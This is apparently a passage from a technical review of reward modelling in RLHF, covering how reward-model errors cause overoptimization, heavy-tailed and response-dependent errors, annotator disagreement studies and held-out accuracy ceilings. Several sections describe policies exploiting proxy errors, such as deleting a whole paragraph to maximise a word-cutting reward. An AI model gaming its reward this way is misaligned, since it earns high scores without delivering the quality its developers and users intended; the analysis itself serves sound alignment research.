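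A reward model with 70 percent accuracy thus delivers 59 percent of the gain that a perfect one would. More samples can make up the difference, but this model would have to choose among about 450 responses to match a perfect one choosing among 16.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives the same proportions in this setting. The optimal policy's gold gain is ρ√(2 × KL) standard deviations, so the 70 percent model again achieves 59 percent of the possible gain at any given KL divergence.

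### Why measured accuracy gives the wrong answer

The formula requires accuracy on clean labels, but developers usually know only the accuracy measured on noisy ones. Using a measured accuracy of 70 percent in the formula gives a real share of 0.35 and a best-of-16 gain of 1.04 standard deviations. If annotators agree with each other 73 percent of the time and their errors are uniform flips, a measured 70 percent corresponds to a clean accuracy of about 79 percent. The real share is then about 0.64, and the gain is 1.41 standard deviations.

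These figures are illustrative because the two calculations assume different kinds of noise. The conversion from measured to clean accuracy assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. The Gaussian model assumes no label noise, only errors in the reward model, which is far more likely to misrank two responses of similar quality than two that clearly differ. The conversion also fails if the reward model has learned the annotators' mistakes.

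Accuracy does not determine the gain outside the Gaussian model either. In best-of-n experiments, Wen and colleagues found that some reward models were far from the predicted curve.

### Why Gaussian errors don't cause a decline

In the Gaussian model, the expected gold reward is ρ² times the proxy reward, with both measured from their averages. As long as the two are positively correlated, a higher proxy reward therefore means a higher expected gold reward, however hard the policy optimizes. Lower accuracy reduces how much the expected gold reward rises for each unit of proxy reward.

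El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the same case but looked only at the highest-scoring options. As the selection becomes stricter, the correlation between proxy and gold reward within the selected group falls toward zero, because the remaining differences in proxy score are mostly noise. But the correlation falls extremely slowly, and the group's average gold reward keeps rising.

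Overoptimization therefore needs some other kind of error. Errors can be extreme, or they can depend on what the response is like.

### Rare, very large errors

A reward model could score responses perfectly except for a glitch, unrelated to quality, that gives one response in 1,000 a random bonus of 10 to 1,000 standard deviations of the gold score. About 0.2 percent of random pairs would contain a glitched response, and the model would order half of those correctly by chance, so its clean accuracy would be 99.9 percent.

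| Responses sampled (n) | Gold gain, 99.9% accuracy with rare glitches | Gold gain, 70% accuracy with Gaussian errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.74 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 2.27 | 1.47 |
| 1,000 | 1.19 | 1.91 |
| 10,000 | about 0 | 2.26 |

With a small n, the glitch rarely appears and the more accurate model does much better. With 1,000 samples, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one response has the glitch, and such a response always wins. With 10,000, at least one response almost certainly has it, so the winner is no better than a response picked at random, and the model with 70 percent accuracy does much better.

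El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed how the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. They assumed the gold reward was spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponentially distributed errors, the average gold reward of the selected options rises and then levels off as optimization increases. With power-law errors, which are extreme much more often, it rises and then falls back to its level before any optimization.

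The reason is how far errors exceed the minimum needed for selection. If selection requires a score of at least 10, a response with a gold reward of 1 needs an error of at least 9, and one with a gold reward of 0 needs at least 10. If errors are exponential, the average excess over the minimum is the same for both responses. If errors follow a power law with density proportional to x^−3.5, the average excess is two-thirds of the minimum, or 6.0 for the better response and 6.7 for the worse one. Under the power law, worse responses therefore tend to have higher scores among those selected.

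How well strong optimization works depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to the gold reward's. If extreme quality is more common than extreme error, a very high score is good evidence of quality, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that strong optimization then works well.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a more general result. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. Power laws meet this definition, but normal distributions are light-tailed.

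Their theorem assumes that the gold reward has a finite average, and that the error is independent of the gold reward and subexponential, which is slightly stricter than heavy-tailed. It also assumes that the gold reward has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, meaning that the probability of the gold reward exceeding x, divided by the probability of the error exceeding x, shrinks faster than 1/x^s for some s greater than 1. Under these conditions, if a policy produces only responses with a proxy reward above some threshold, its expected gold reward returns to its average before optimization as the threshold rises.

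A KL penalty may not help. Kwa and colleagues also proved that, if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, then for any target and any limit there is a policy whose average proxy reward is above the target and whose KL divergence from the starting model is below the limit. They construct such a policy by moving a small amount of probability to responses with enormous scores.

For example, suppose the starting model's chance of producing a response with a proxy reward above x is 1/x³. Its reward then exceeds 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy that exceeds 1,000 once in a thousand responses gains at least 1 point of average reward, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only about 0.013. At higher thresholds, the same gain requires arbitrarily little KL divergence. If the chance were e^(−x) instead, the KL divergence needed to gain 1 point this way would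 approach 1 as the threshold rose, so the KL penalty would still work.

This proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary KL-penalized training is more likely to raise both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, which may still improve the gold reward. They also proved that weakening the penalty raises the expected gold reward without limit if the gold reward has no upper limit, the error is independent of it, and both are light-tailed.

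To see which case applies in practice, they examined the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. So were the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens, though Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. A search for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores also found none that would raise the average reward much at a low KL divergence. Using the best one in 1 percent of responses would add less than 0.03 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13.

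This is indirect evidence against heavy tails in these two models, because the tests measured the reward and not the error. No search can cover more than a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a sampling test would also miss a flaw that only a trained policy would learn to reach.

### Errors that depend on the response

According to these results, light-tailed errors shouldn't cause overoptimization if they are independent of the gold reward. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured look light-tailed, yet experiments with gold reward models show clear overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that depend on the gold reward.

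They give an example in which the gold reward has a standard normal distribution. Responses between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with a variance of 4, and all others receive no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But only middling responses can now get a very high score by luck, and at high thresholds they vastly outnumber the truly excellent ones. The expected gold reward levels off at 1 instead of rising without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the lucky responses cluster at the top of the middling range, where they need the least luck.)

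If the errors instead affect only responses with gold rewards below −1, the same reasoning gives a limit of −1, which is worse than no optimization. El-Mhamdi and Hoang built a more extreme case, in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have heavier tails for worse options. Strong enough optimization then makes the expected gold reward arbitrarily bad.

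Theorists haven't settled how much dependence between the goal and the error matters in general. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, report that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed. The example with errors on poor responses shows that this can't hold for every form of dependence. The paper also gives an example with a light-tailed goal and heavy-tailed errors in which overoptimization occurs.

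For language models, the most relevant form of dependence is probably an error linked to a feature that the policy can increase. Return to the 120-word paragraph from the job application, and let x be the number of words that an edit cuts. Suppose the gold reward is

gold = x(120 − x) / 3,600

The true reward is 0 for an unedited paragraph, reaches 1 when the edit cuts half the words, and returns to 0 when nothing is left. If the edits in the training data cut between 10 and 40 words, cutting more is always better within that range. A reward model that gives a fixed number of points for each word cut ranks every pair of these edits correctly, so its clean accuracy on similar test pairs is 100 percent.

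Light optimization against this reward model improves the policy, but heavy optimization leads it to delete the whole paragraph, which earns the highest proxy reward and a gold reward of 0. This happens even though every label was correct and the scores had no randomness. More labels on edits of the same kind wouldn't expose the error, but a few labels on edits that cut 80 or 100 words would.

### Low average error is not enough

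In both the glitch and the word-cutting examples, the reward model is accurate on the responses that the starting model usually writes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much protection this accuracy gives. They compared the reward model's squared error, averaged over the starting model's responses, with regret, the gap in gold reward between a good comparison policy and the policy that developers get.

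They proved that in the worst case the regret of best-of-n sampling grows at least as fast as ε√n, apart from logarithmic factors, where ε is the square root of that average squared error. This is because a small average can hide a large error on rare responses. If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward model could be exactly right on 99 percent of responses and wrong by 0.5 on the other 1 percent. A user who sees one response will rarely notice the error. With n = 100, at least one of the badly scored responses appears 63 percent of the time, and best-of-n may well select it if the error is an overestimate.

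Drawing more responses also makes it more likely that at least one is good. The best n balances the two effects, but Huang and colleagues point out that developers may have no way of knowing what it is for a given prompt.

Huang and colleagues proved that the worst-case regret of any selection method, not only best-of-n, grows with ε and with how rarely the starting model writes the kind of response the comparison policy favors. They designed a method that comes close to the lowest possible worst-case regret and, unlike best-of-n, has a guarantee that doesn't weaken as n grows. It does this by limiting how strongly selection can favor responses the starting model rarely writes.

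These are worst-case results, so a particular reward model may do much better. But they show that neither a low average error nor high accuracy on typical responses proves that heavy optimization is safe.

### Redrawn noise and persistent error

Whether a policy can exploit an error also depends on whether the error recurs. Redrawn noise changes each time the same response is scored, as if the reward model added a dice roll to each score. Persistent error, such as the extra points for every word cut, recurs whenever the same kind of response comes up.

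Reinforcement learning handles noise well if the noise is redrawn each time a response is scored and averages zero for every response. A score that is too high makes a response slightly more likely, a score that is too low makes it less likely, and over many samples the two effects cancel. The noise makes training slower and less stable, but it doesn't change which policy has the highest expected reward. Persistent error doesn't cancel, because it rewards the same flaw every time, so the policy learns to produce that flaw.

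Best-of-n sampling is more vulnerable to redrawn noise because it normally scores each response once and keeps the one with the highest score, so the losses in the Gaussian table apply in full. Repeated scoring can recover part of these losses. At 70 percent accuracy, scoring each of sixteen responses four times and averaging would raise the gold gain from 1.04 to 1.45 standard deviations. If the errors were persistent, all four scores would be the same and the gain would stay at 1.04.

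A trained reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so nearly all of its error is persistent, including error that began as random label flips. With unlimited labels, the flips would average out, apart from the shrinkage, but in a finite dataset they leave some accidental patterns that the model learns. If by chance too many labels favor edits that open with a question, the reward model may overrate every such edit.

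Accidental patterns do more harm when they are more general. A policy can't learn much from an error confined to one exact wording, which it may never write again, but it can easily learn to open with a question if the reward model happens to favor responses that do. Collecting more independent labels shrinks accidental patterns but doesn't reduce a bias that the annotators share, because the reward model learns that bias as part of the preference.

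## Annotation studies: how often people agree and why they differ

In the best-documented preference projects, two people who compare the same responses make the same choice about 63 to 77 percent of the time. Few datasets contain the repeated labels needed to distinguish carelessness from differences in taste.

### Agreement in the early projects

In 2019, OpenAI first tried to train summarizers on human preferences, using labelers who picked the best of four summaries of a Reddit post. Labelers agreed with one another 46 percent of the time, and the project's researchers agreed with one another 61 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The resulting policies mostly copied sentences from the source text, which the researchers blamed on the quality of the labels.

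Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labelers more closely. They showed new labelers which summary the researchers preferred and why, answered questions in a chat room, and dismissed the weakest performers. When choosing between two summaries, their labelers agreed with one another 72 percent of the time.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports almost the same figure for a much wider range of tasks. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and those who produced the training data agreed 72.6 percent of the time. A separate group that had not taken the project's screening test agreed 77.3 percent of the time. The test selected people who were good at spotting harmful outputs and sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, so it wasn't designed mainly to raise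 agreement.

Anthropic gave its annotators more freedom in a chatbot project published the same year. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and used their own judgment to pick the more helpful reply at each turn. The company's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on roughly 63 percent of about 320 comparisons, though they suspected the sample was unrepresentative. This figure does not show how often crowdworkers agreed with one another.

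Kappa, with random guessing as the baseline, puts the four-way and two-way choices on one scale:

| Project | Who is compared | Options | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Labelers with each other | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Researchers with each other | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Labelers with each other | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
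| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Researchers with each other | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Training labelers | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Held-out labelers | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic chatbot, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |

From the first summarization project to the second, the researchers' agreement hardly changed, while the hired labelers' agreement rose nearly to the researchers' level. Closer supervision probably helped, although the summaries also came from different models.

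Agreement also depends on which responses people compare. In the 2020 project, researchers agreed about 65 percent of the time when both summaries came from the same policy, and about 80 percent when one came from a model and the other from the post's author. *Llama 2* (2023) found a similar pattern when three annotators compared finished chatbots on a seven-point scale. It measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses. AC2 was about 0.37 for pairs of models with similar win rates and about 0.55 when one model was clearly better. Meta used these labels to evaluate the models, not to train its reward models.

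Stiennon and colleagues also found that taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. That is close to the 78 percent expected if all pairs were equally noisy. If some pairs were clear and labelers chose at random on the rest, taking the majority would produce no gain. The accuracy ceiling for this dataset is therefore probably closer to 83 percent, the top of its possible range, than to 72 percent. However, the comparison covers only pairs with enough labels, and the paper gives no margin of error for the gain.

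### Datasets with several labels per pair

Two more recent datasets have several judgments of every pair. MultiPref, the dataset from *Whose Gold?* in which experts and crowdworkers often chose differently, has four labels per pair. Its experts have a graduate degree in a relevant field. *ResponseRank* (2025), which used MultiPref to train reward models, reports that the dataset had 227 annotators. After removing pairs with very long texts, it found that 26 percent of the labels were ties. HelpSteer2, from NVIDIA, has three to five annotators per pair.

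Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa like the one Uto used for essay grades, and found 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it in 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

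Measured agreement depends on how annotators give their answers. In HelpSteer2, they first rated each response from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the difference between ratings. The annotators also compared the responses directly, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.49 for those comparisons. These comparisons captured distinctions that the ratings missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5 percent of cases.

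Data cleaning changes agreement figures even more. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair and discarded the 10 percent of pairs on which even those labels were far apart. This raised kappa to 0.84. Also dropping pairs with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.88.

Much of this increase would occur even if the labels were random. At least three of any five coin flips match, so keeping the three most similar would produce perfect agreement. A kappa calculated after such a selection is a poor guide to how often two people will agree on a new pair.

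Annotators can also agree often because they share a bias. In HelpSteer2, annotators favored the second response in 41.6 percent of pairs and the first in 36.5 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that people favor whichever response they read last. In the Anthropic project, crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that did not work, even though their instructions discouraged rewarding false information.

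### Experts and judgments of writing

Experts don't necessarily agree with one another more than hired labelers do. In the 2020 summarization project, the two groups' agreement rates differed by one percentage point, well within the margin of error. Discussion seems to matter more than expertise, since the researchers' agreement rose to about 95 percent when they discussed their comparisons.

For judgments of style, agreement can fall close to chance. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) describes work on "AI slop", a loose term for text that reads as mass-produced, by Shaib and colleagues, who surveyed 19 practitioners, including writers, journalists and linguists, to define the term. When annotators then marked texts as slop or not, kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from −0.15, worse than chance, to 0.29. A statistic less sensitive to how common each label is ranged from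 0.12 to 0.42.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) had three experts rate supportive replies. On one set of conversations, their median chance-corrected agreement was 0.53 for empathy and 0.28 for fluency. The fluency figure may be lower because most replies were fluent, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

Averaging several people's ratings makes them more reliable for tasks like these. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people rated AI-written interpretations of text for accuracy, nuance and coherence. The reliability of a single rating was 0.49 to 0.55, so about half the variation reflected differences between the texts and the rest came from the raters. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four independent ratings has a reliability of 0.8.

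Agreement differs between studies partly because some tasks leave more to the rater's judgment. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that three raters agreed most on image generation, the only one of its three tasks with an external target to match. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) reports AC2 values of 0.52 to 0.87 for ratings of chatbot conversations, mostly above the range for Llama 2. But its raters scored conversations on qualities such as factual accuracy and comprehensibility, while the Llama 2 annotators judged which response was more helpful overall.

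Two annotators judging an edit to a job application can check whether the edit keeps the right dates or stays under a word limit, but they may still disagree about its tone or which example to drop.

### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, which they grouped into four classes: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals, and errors in the responses. One pair can have several causes. The table shows the categories outside the refusal class.

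| Source of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows several readings | A request to pretend to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 or 53 words on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Different ways of organizing a comparison of hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
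| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | A mistake that one annotator misses or minds less | 14% | 24% |

The remaining categories concern questions about refusals, such as whether a model should decline a request and which of two refusals is better worded. These came up mostly in MultiPref.

More than three-quarters of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt, so Zhang and colleagues attribute most of them to individual preferences rather than annotator mistakes. This matters for the common description of reward models as biased toward long answers, because annotators may favor length on average but often disagree about how long an answer should be.

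The evidence for this conclusion is indirect because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses, and almost any two responses differ in length or format. If one annotator clicked at random on the question about necklaces, the disagreement could look like a dispute over length. The researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58 on 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their categories show that people had plausible reasons to disagree, but checking whether a preference was stable would require a second label from the same annotator.

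### Asking the same person again

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking annotators against their own earlier answers, because checking them against an expert penalizes careful annotators whose tastes differ from the expert's. In the paper's model, an annotator judges some pairs carefully and answers the rest at random.

A simplified version shows how much repeated labels can reveal. Suppose an annotator pays attention to a share a of the pairs, always makes the same choice when paying attention, and flips a coin otherwise. Let T be the probability that two attentive annotators make the same choice. Then

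self-agreement = (1 + a²) / 2

agreement between two people = [1 + a²(2T − 1)] / 2

The same agreement rate between two people can have different causes. Suppose they agree 73 percent of the time. If each would repeat 90 percent of their own choices, then T, the share of comparisons on which their stable preferences match, is 79 percent, so most of their disagreement reflects differences in taste. If each would repeat only 75 percent, T is 96 percent, and nearly all of their disagreement comes from inattention. In the four language tasks that Xu and Jurgens cite, people were consistent with themselves about 75 percent of the time, but those tasks were not comparisons of chatbot responses.

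Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared ratings that the same person gave to very similar items in two existing datasets. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is, both on 100-point scales. The researchers counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent, and found this in 20 percent of the repeated ratings in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms.

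They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56 percent of such pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20 percent unless consistent annotators supplied most of the pairs, or the median leaves out annotators who were never inconsistent.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the annotator had given different scores to identical replies to the same prompt. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same routine answer to "Hello". Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers that people give without holding an opinion. In another 14, the annotator seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For example, one annotator gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive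 the second. Since the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the counts don't measure how common each type is among all labels.

In PluriHarms, wording also affected the ratings. When two prompts had the same meaning, 71 percent of annotators' paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17 percent differed by more than 30. One annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. These rates come from only three pairs of prompts, so they could be quite different for other prompts.

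Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affected the overall results. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. This alone does not prove a bias, because removing people at random from a small panel would also flip some close verdicts. Stronger evidence is that the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistency was not symmetric noise around a shared opinion.

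The paper's abstract describes the 13-point difference as the effect of filtering, but the analysis reports it as the gap between the more and less consistent halves. If both halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by about 6.5 points.

The scale might explain part of the gap. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 will appear consistent whether or not they read carefully, because their scores have little room to vary. The result also concerns harm ratings of single prompts, and consistency may differ when annotators choose between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

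### Noise rates estimated by software

Repeated labels are expensive, so some researchers estimate noise from a single set of labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, an open-source program that flags labels that conflict with a trained classifier's predictions. It flagged 39 percent of samples in HH-RLHF, the public dataset from Anthropic's chatbot project, and 48 percent in SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. It flagged 3.6 percent in HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2.

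A label is flagged when a classifier disagrees with the annotator, and either can be wrong. A classifier that guessed at random would disagree with half of all two-way labels, even if every label were correct. The 48 percent for SHP could therefore mean that its labels are very noisy, or that the classifier learned very little from them.

Another problem with the HH-RLHF figure is that the classifier seems to have been given each response separately. Pan and colleagues counted 321,600 samples, about twice the number of comparisons in the dataset. Whether annotators chose a response depends on the alternative, so a good response can be rejected and a poor one chosen.

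Suppose a classifier is given the exact quality of each response but not the response it was paired with. If the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution of quality, the classifier's best predictions of whether each response won will conflict with a quarter of the labels, even if annotators never make a mistake.

HelpSteer's low rate isn't directly comparable either, because its annotators rated responses individually. The software can also miss errors that annotators share, because the classifier learns to predict them. The percentage of labels flagged is therefore a poor estimate of the flip rate, although the flags can help developers decide which labels to check by hand.

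### Error to remove or information to keep

Several findings support treating disagreement as error. People contradict themselves on identical items, majority votes agree with researchers more often than individual labelers do, and researchers resolve most of their disagreements through discussion. The last finding is ambiguous, though, because a researcher may change their answer after a colleague points out a missed detail or just to reach a consensus.

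Other findings support treating disagreement as information about differing values. Many disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are about length, format or refusals, where reasonable users want different things. It is especially hard to explain disagreements as close calls when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, though some of those answers could still be careless.

Individual voters' preferences can also differ sharply from the overall ranking. Roongta and colleagues describe a study in which Garbacea and colleagues fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking of models for each of 115 voters in an online arena, where users compare responses from anonymous models. The average correlation between these rankings and the overall ranking was only 0.04, and for 57 percent of voters the correlation was near zero or negative. When they used Elo ratings instead, the average correlation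 rose to 0.43. Since the voters were the same in both analyses, the low correlations partly reflect how hard it is to estimate one person's ranking.

Removing disputed labels can also discard useful data. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding workers who agreed less often with others did not help either.

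Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models separated the scores of diverging pairs about as widely as those of pairs on which annotators agreed. Training on all the individual labels instead of the majority choice made the models less confident overall, but they still didn't distinguish diverging pairs from agreed ones. The researchers got better results with a model that predicts a range of scores for each response. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen agreed one, was 0.16 higher than that of standard reward models.

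Some disagreements come from different readings of the instructions rather than from slips or differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would give the same answers if asked again, so repeated labels would not reveal the misunderstanding. If annotators disagree about the two job application edits because the instructions omit a word limit, adding one could resolve the disagreement without more votes.

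## Held-out tests: why reward models often score 65 to 75 percent

In held-out tests, reward models usually match 60 to 75 percent of individual human choices. Label noise explains only part of the shortfall, since on several test sets a later model beat the apparent limit by 10 points or more.

### Accuracy by dataset, size and year

In 2023 Meta tested its Llama 2 reward models on its own held-out labels and on those of other projects. Most later tests use votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two anonymous models. One set of these votes forms the human preference part of PPE, a benchmark for reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses that set to compare its models with earlier ones, and *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study the effect of scale. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward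 Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) selects arena votes on everyday and creative requests. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a reward model that the arena's operator built for itself.

| Labels | Reward model | Parameters | Year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT labelers | OpenAI's InstructGPT model | 6B | 2022 | 72.4% |
| OpenAI's Reddit summaries | Llama 2 helpfulness model | up to 70B | 2023 | 75.5% |
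| Anthropic helpfulness | Llama 2 helpfulness model | up to 70B | 2023 | 72.0% |
| Meta helpfulness | Llama 2 helpfulness model | up to 70B | 2023 | 63.2% |
| Reddit votes (SHP) | Llama 2 helpfulness model | up to 70B | 2023 | 80.0% |
| Arena votes (PPE) | ArmoRM | 8B | 2024 | 60.6% |
| Arena votes (PPE) | INF-ORM | 70B | 2024 | 64.2% |
| Arena votes (PPE), adjusted for style | WorldPM, fine-tuned | 72B | 2025 | 68.9% |
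| Arena votes (PPE) | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 8B | 2025 | 77.3% |
| Arena votes, everyday requests | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 8B | 2025 | 68.7% |
| Arena votes, general requests | Arena's own model | 32B | 2026 | 74.2% |

Meta's helpfulness reward model scored from 63 to 80 percent, depending on whose labels it had to predict. Its 80 percent on Reddit votes also shows that those labels can't be as noisy as the Cleanlab estimate suggested. If 48 percent of them were random reversals, no model could match more than 52 percent.

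Scores in this range have three main explanations. The labels may be too noisy for any model to score higher, the reward model may have too little data or capacity, or the people who labeled the training data may have different preferences from those who labeled the test data.

### Clear pairs and close pairs

Meta's annotators also recorded how much better the chosen response was. Accuracy depended heavily on the answer:

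| Annotator's judgment | Helpfulness model on helpfulness labels | Safety model on safety labels |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Label noise would produce this pattern because annotators agree less on close pairs, but so would a weak reward model, because small differences are harder to detect. The top row is more informative. The helpfulness model still missed 19 percent of the pairs that annotators found clearest, while the safety model missed only 6 percent on its own task. For some of the pairs the helpfulness model missed, another annotator might have preferred the other response just as strongly, but the rest are probably the model's errors.

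A reward model's average accuracy across all pairs depends on how many close pairs the test contains. Anthropic dropped comparisons where the crowdworker gave the weakest preference, and Meta kept them. If a third of Meta's helpfulness labels were this weak, dropping them would raise the same model's average from 63.2 to 67.5 percent.

The test also gets harder when better policies write the responses. When Anthropic restricted its 2022 test to pairs in which both responses had high scores, its reward model's accuracy fell. Two good responses are harder to tell apart, and the training data contained few such pairs. This may help explain why measured accuracy has not risen steadily, since newer datasets tend to compare responses from stronger models.

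Anthropic also found that its helpfulness models predicted well-calibrated probabilities. As with soft labels, good calibration doesn't show that a model has reached the accuracy ceiling, because a model that can't tell two responses apart can still be well calibrated if it gives them similar scores.

### A worked example: OpenAI's summaries

The ceiling can be estimated for the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues released. Their labelers agreed with one another 72 percent of the time, which puts the ceiling between 72 percent and

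(1 + √(2 × 0.72 − 1)) / 2 = 83 percent

The best model in the table above scored 75.5 percent, which is above the agreement rate. Apart from sampling error, this rules out a ceiling below that score. The gain from majority votes described earlier suggests that the true ceiling is near the top of the range. In that case, label errors would lower a perfect model's score by about 17 points, and this model's own errors lower its score by about 8 more. If label errors are uniform flips, the model's accuracy on error-free labels is about 88 percent.

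The estimate depends on which pairs the agreement figure describes. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 65 percent of the time on summaries from the same policy. If the test pairs were that hard, the ceiling would be at most 77 percent, and the model would be within 2 points of it.

InstructGPT's figures are less conclusive. Its labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, which is consistent with an accuracy ceiling anywhere from 72.6 to 83.6 percent. The reward model's 72.4 percent accuracy could therefore be almost at the ceiling or about 11 points below it.

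The ceiling also depends on how developers turn judgments into labels. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test built from long research reports, three annotators with doctoral-level training ranked the reports independently and agreed 63 percent of the time. After they discussed their rankings, agreement rose to about 85 percent. A reward model tested against the rankings made after discussion would probably have a much higher ceiling.

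In graphic design, Zhu and colleagues calculated a second ceiling of 76.7 percent. They assumed a model that matches the majority of five designers whenever the vote is five to zero or four to one, and guesses when it is three to two. A model could exceed that figure if it learned anything about which way the close votes tend to go.

### More data and larger models

If reward models have too little data or capacity, their accuracy should rise as developers add either, and in the early projects it did rise, slowly. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites an estimate from the summarization project that each doubling of the training data added about 1.1 percentage points, up to 65,000 examples. If that rate continued, a model that was 70 percent accurate with 65,000 labels would need about 1.5 million, or 23 times as many, to reach 75 percent. Anthropic found steady gains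 from both data and model size, and the accuracy of Meta's reward models was still rising when the company stopped collecting data.

Shen and colleagues trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. The gains per doubling were largest on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, at 2.4 to 4.7 points. On every dataset, the largest models gained less from a doubling than the smaller ones. A ceiling would have this effect, because larger models start closer to it. But larger models may also need fewer examples because they learned more before preference training.

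The PPE results show that reward models can plateau well below the achievable accuracy. Eight open reward models that predate Skywork-Reward-V2, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, all scored between 59 and 64 percent on the arena votes. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model later reached 77.3 percent, and an experimental version reached 79.8 percent.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to better labels. They had people check a small part of a set of public preference data, using search engines and other tools. AI judges that had seen these checked examples then labeled or filtered the rest, which left 26 million pairs. In a test with an early version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial model, while adding checked pairs brought steady gains.

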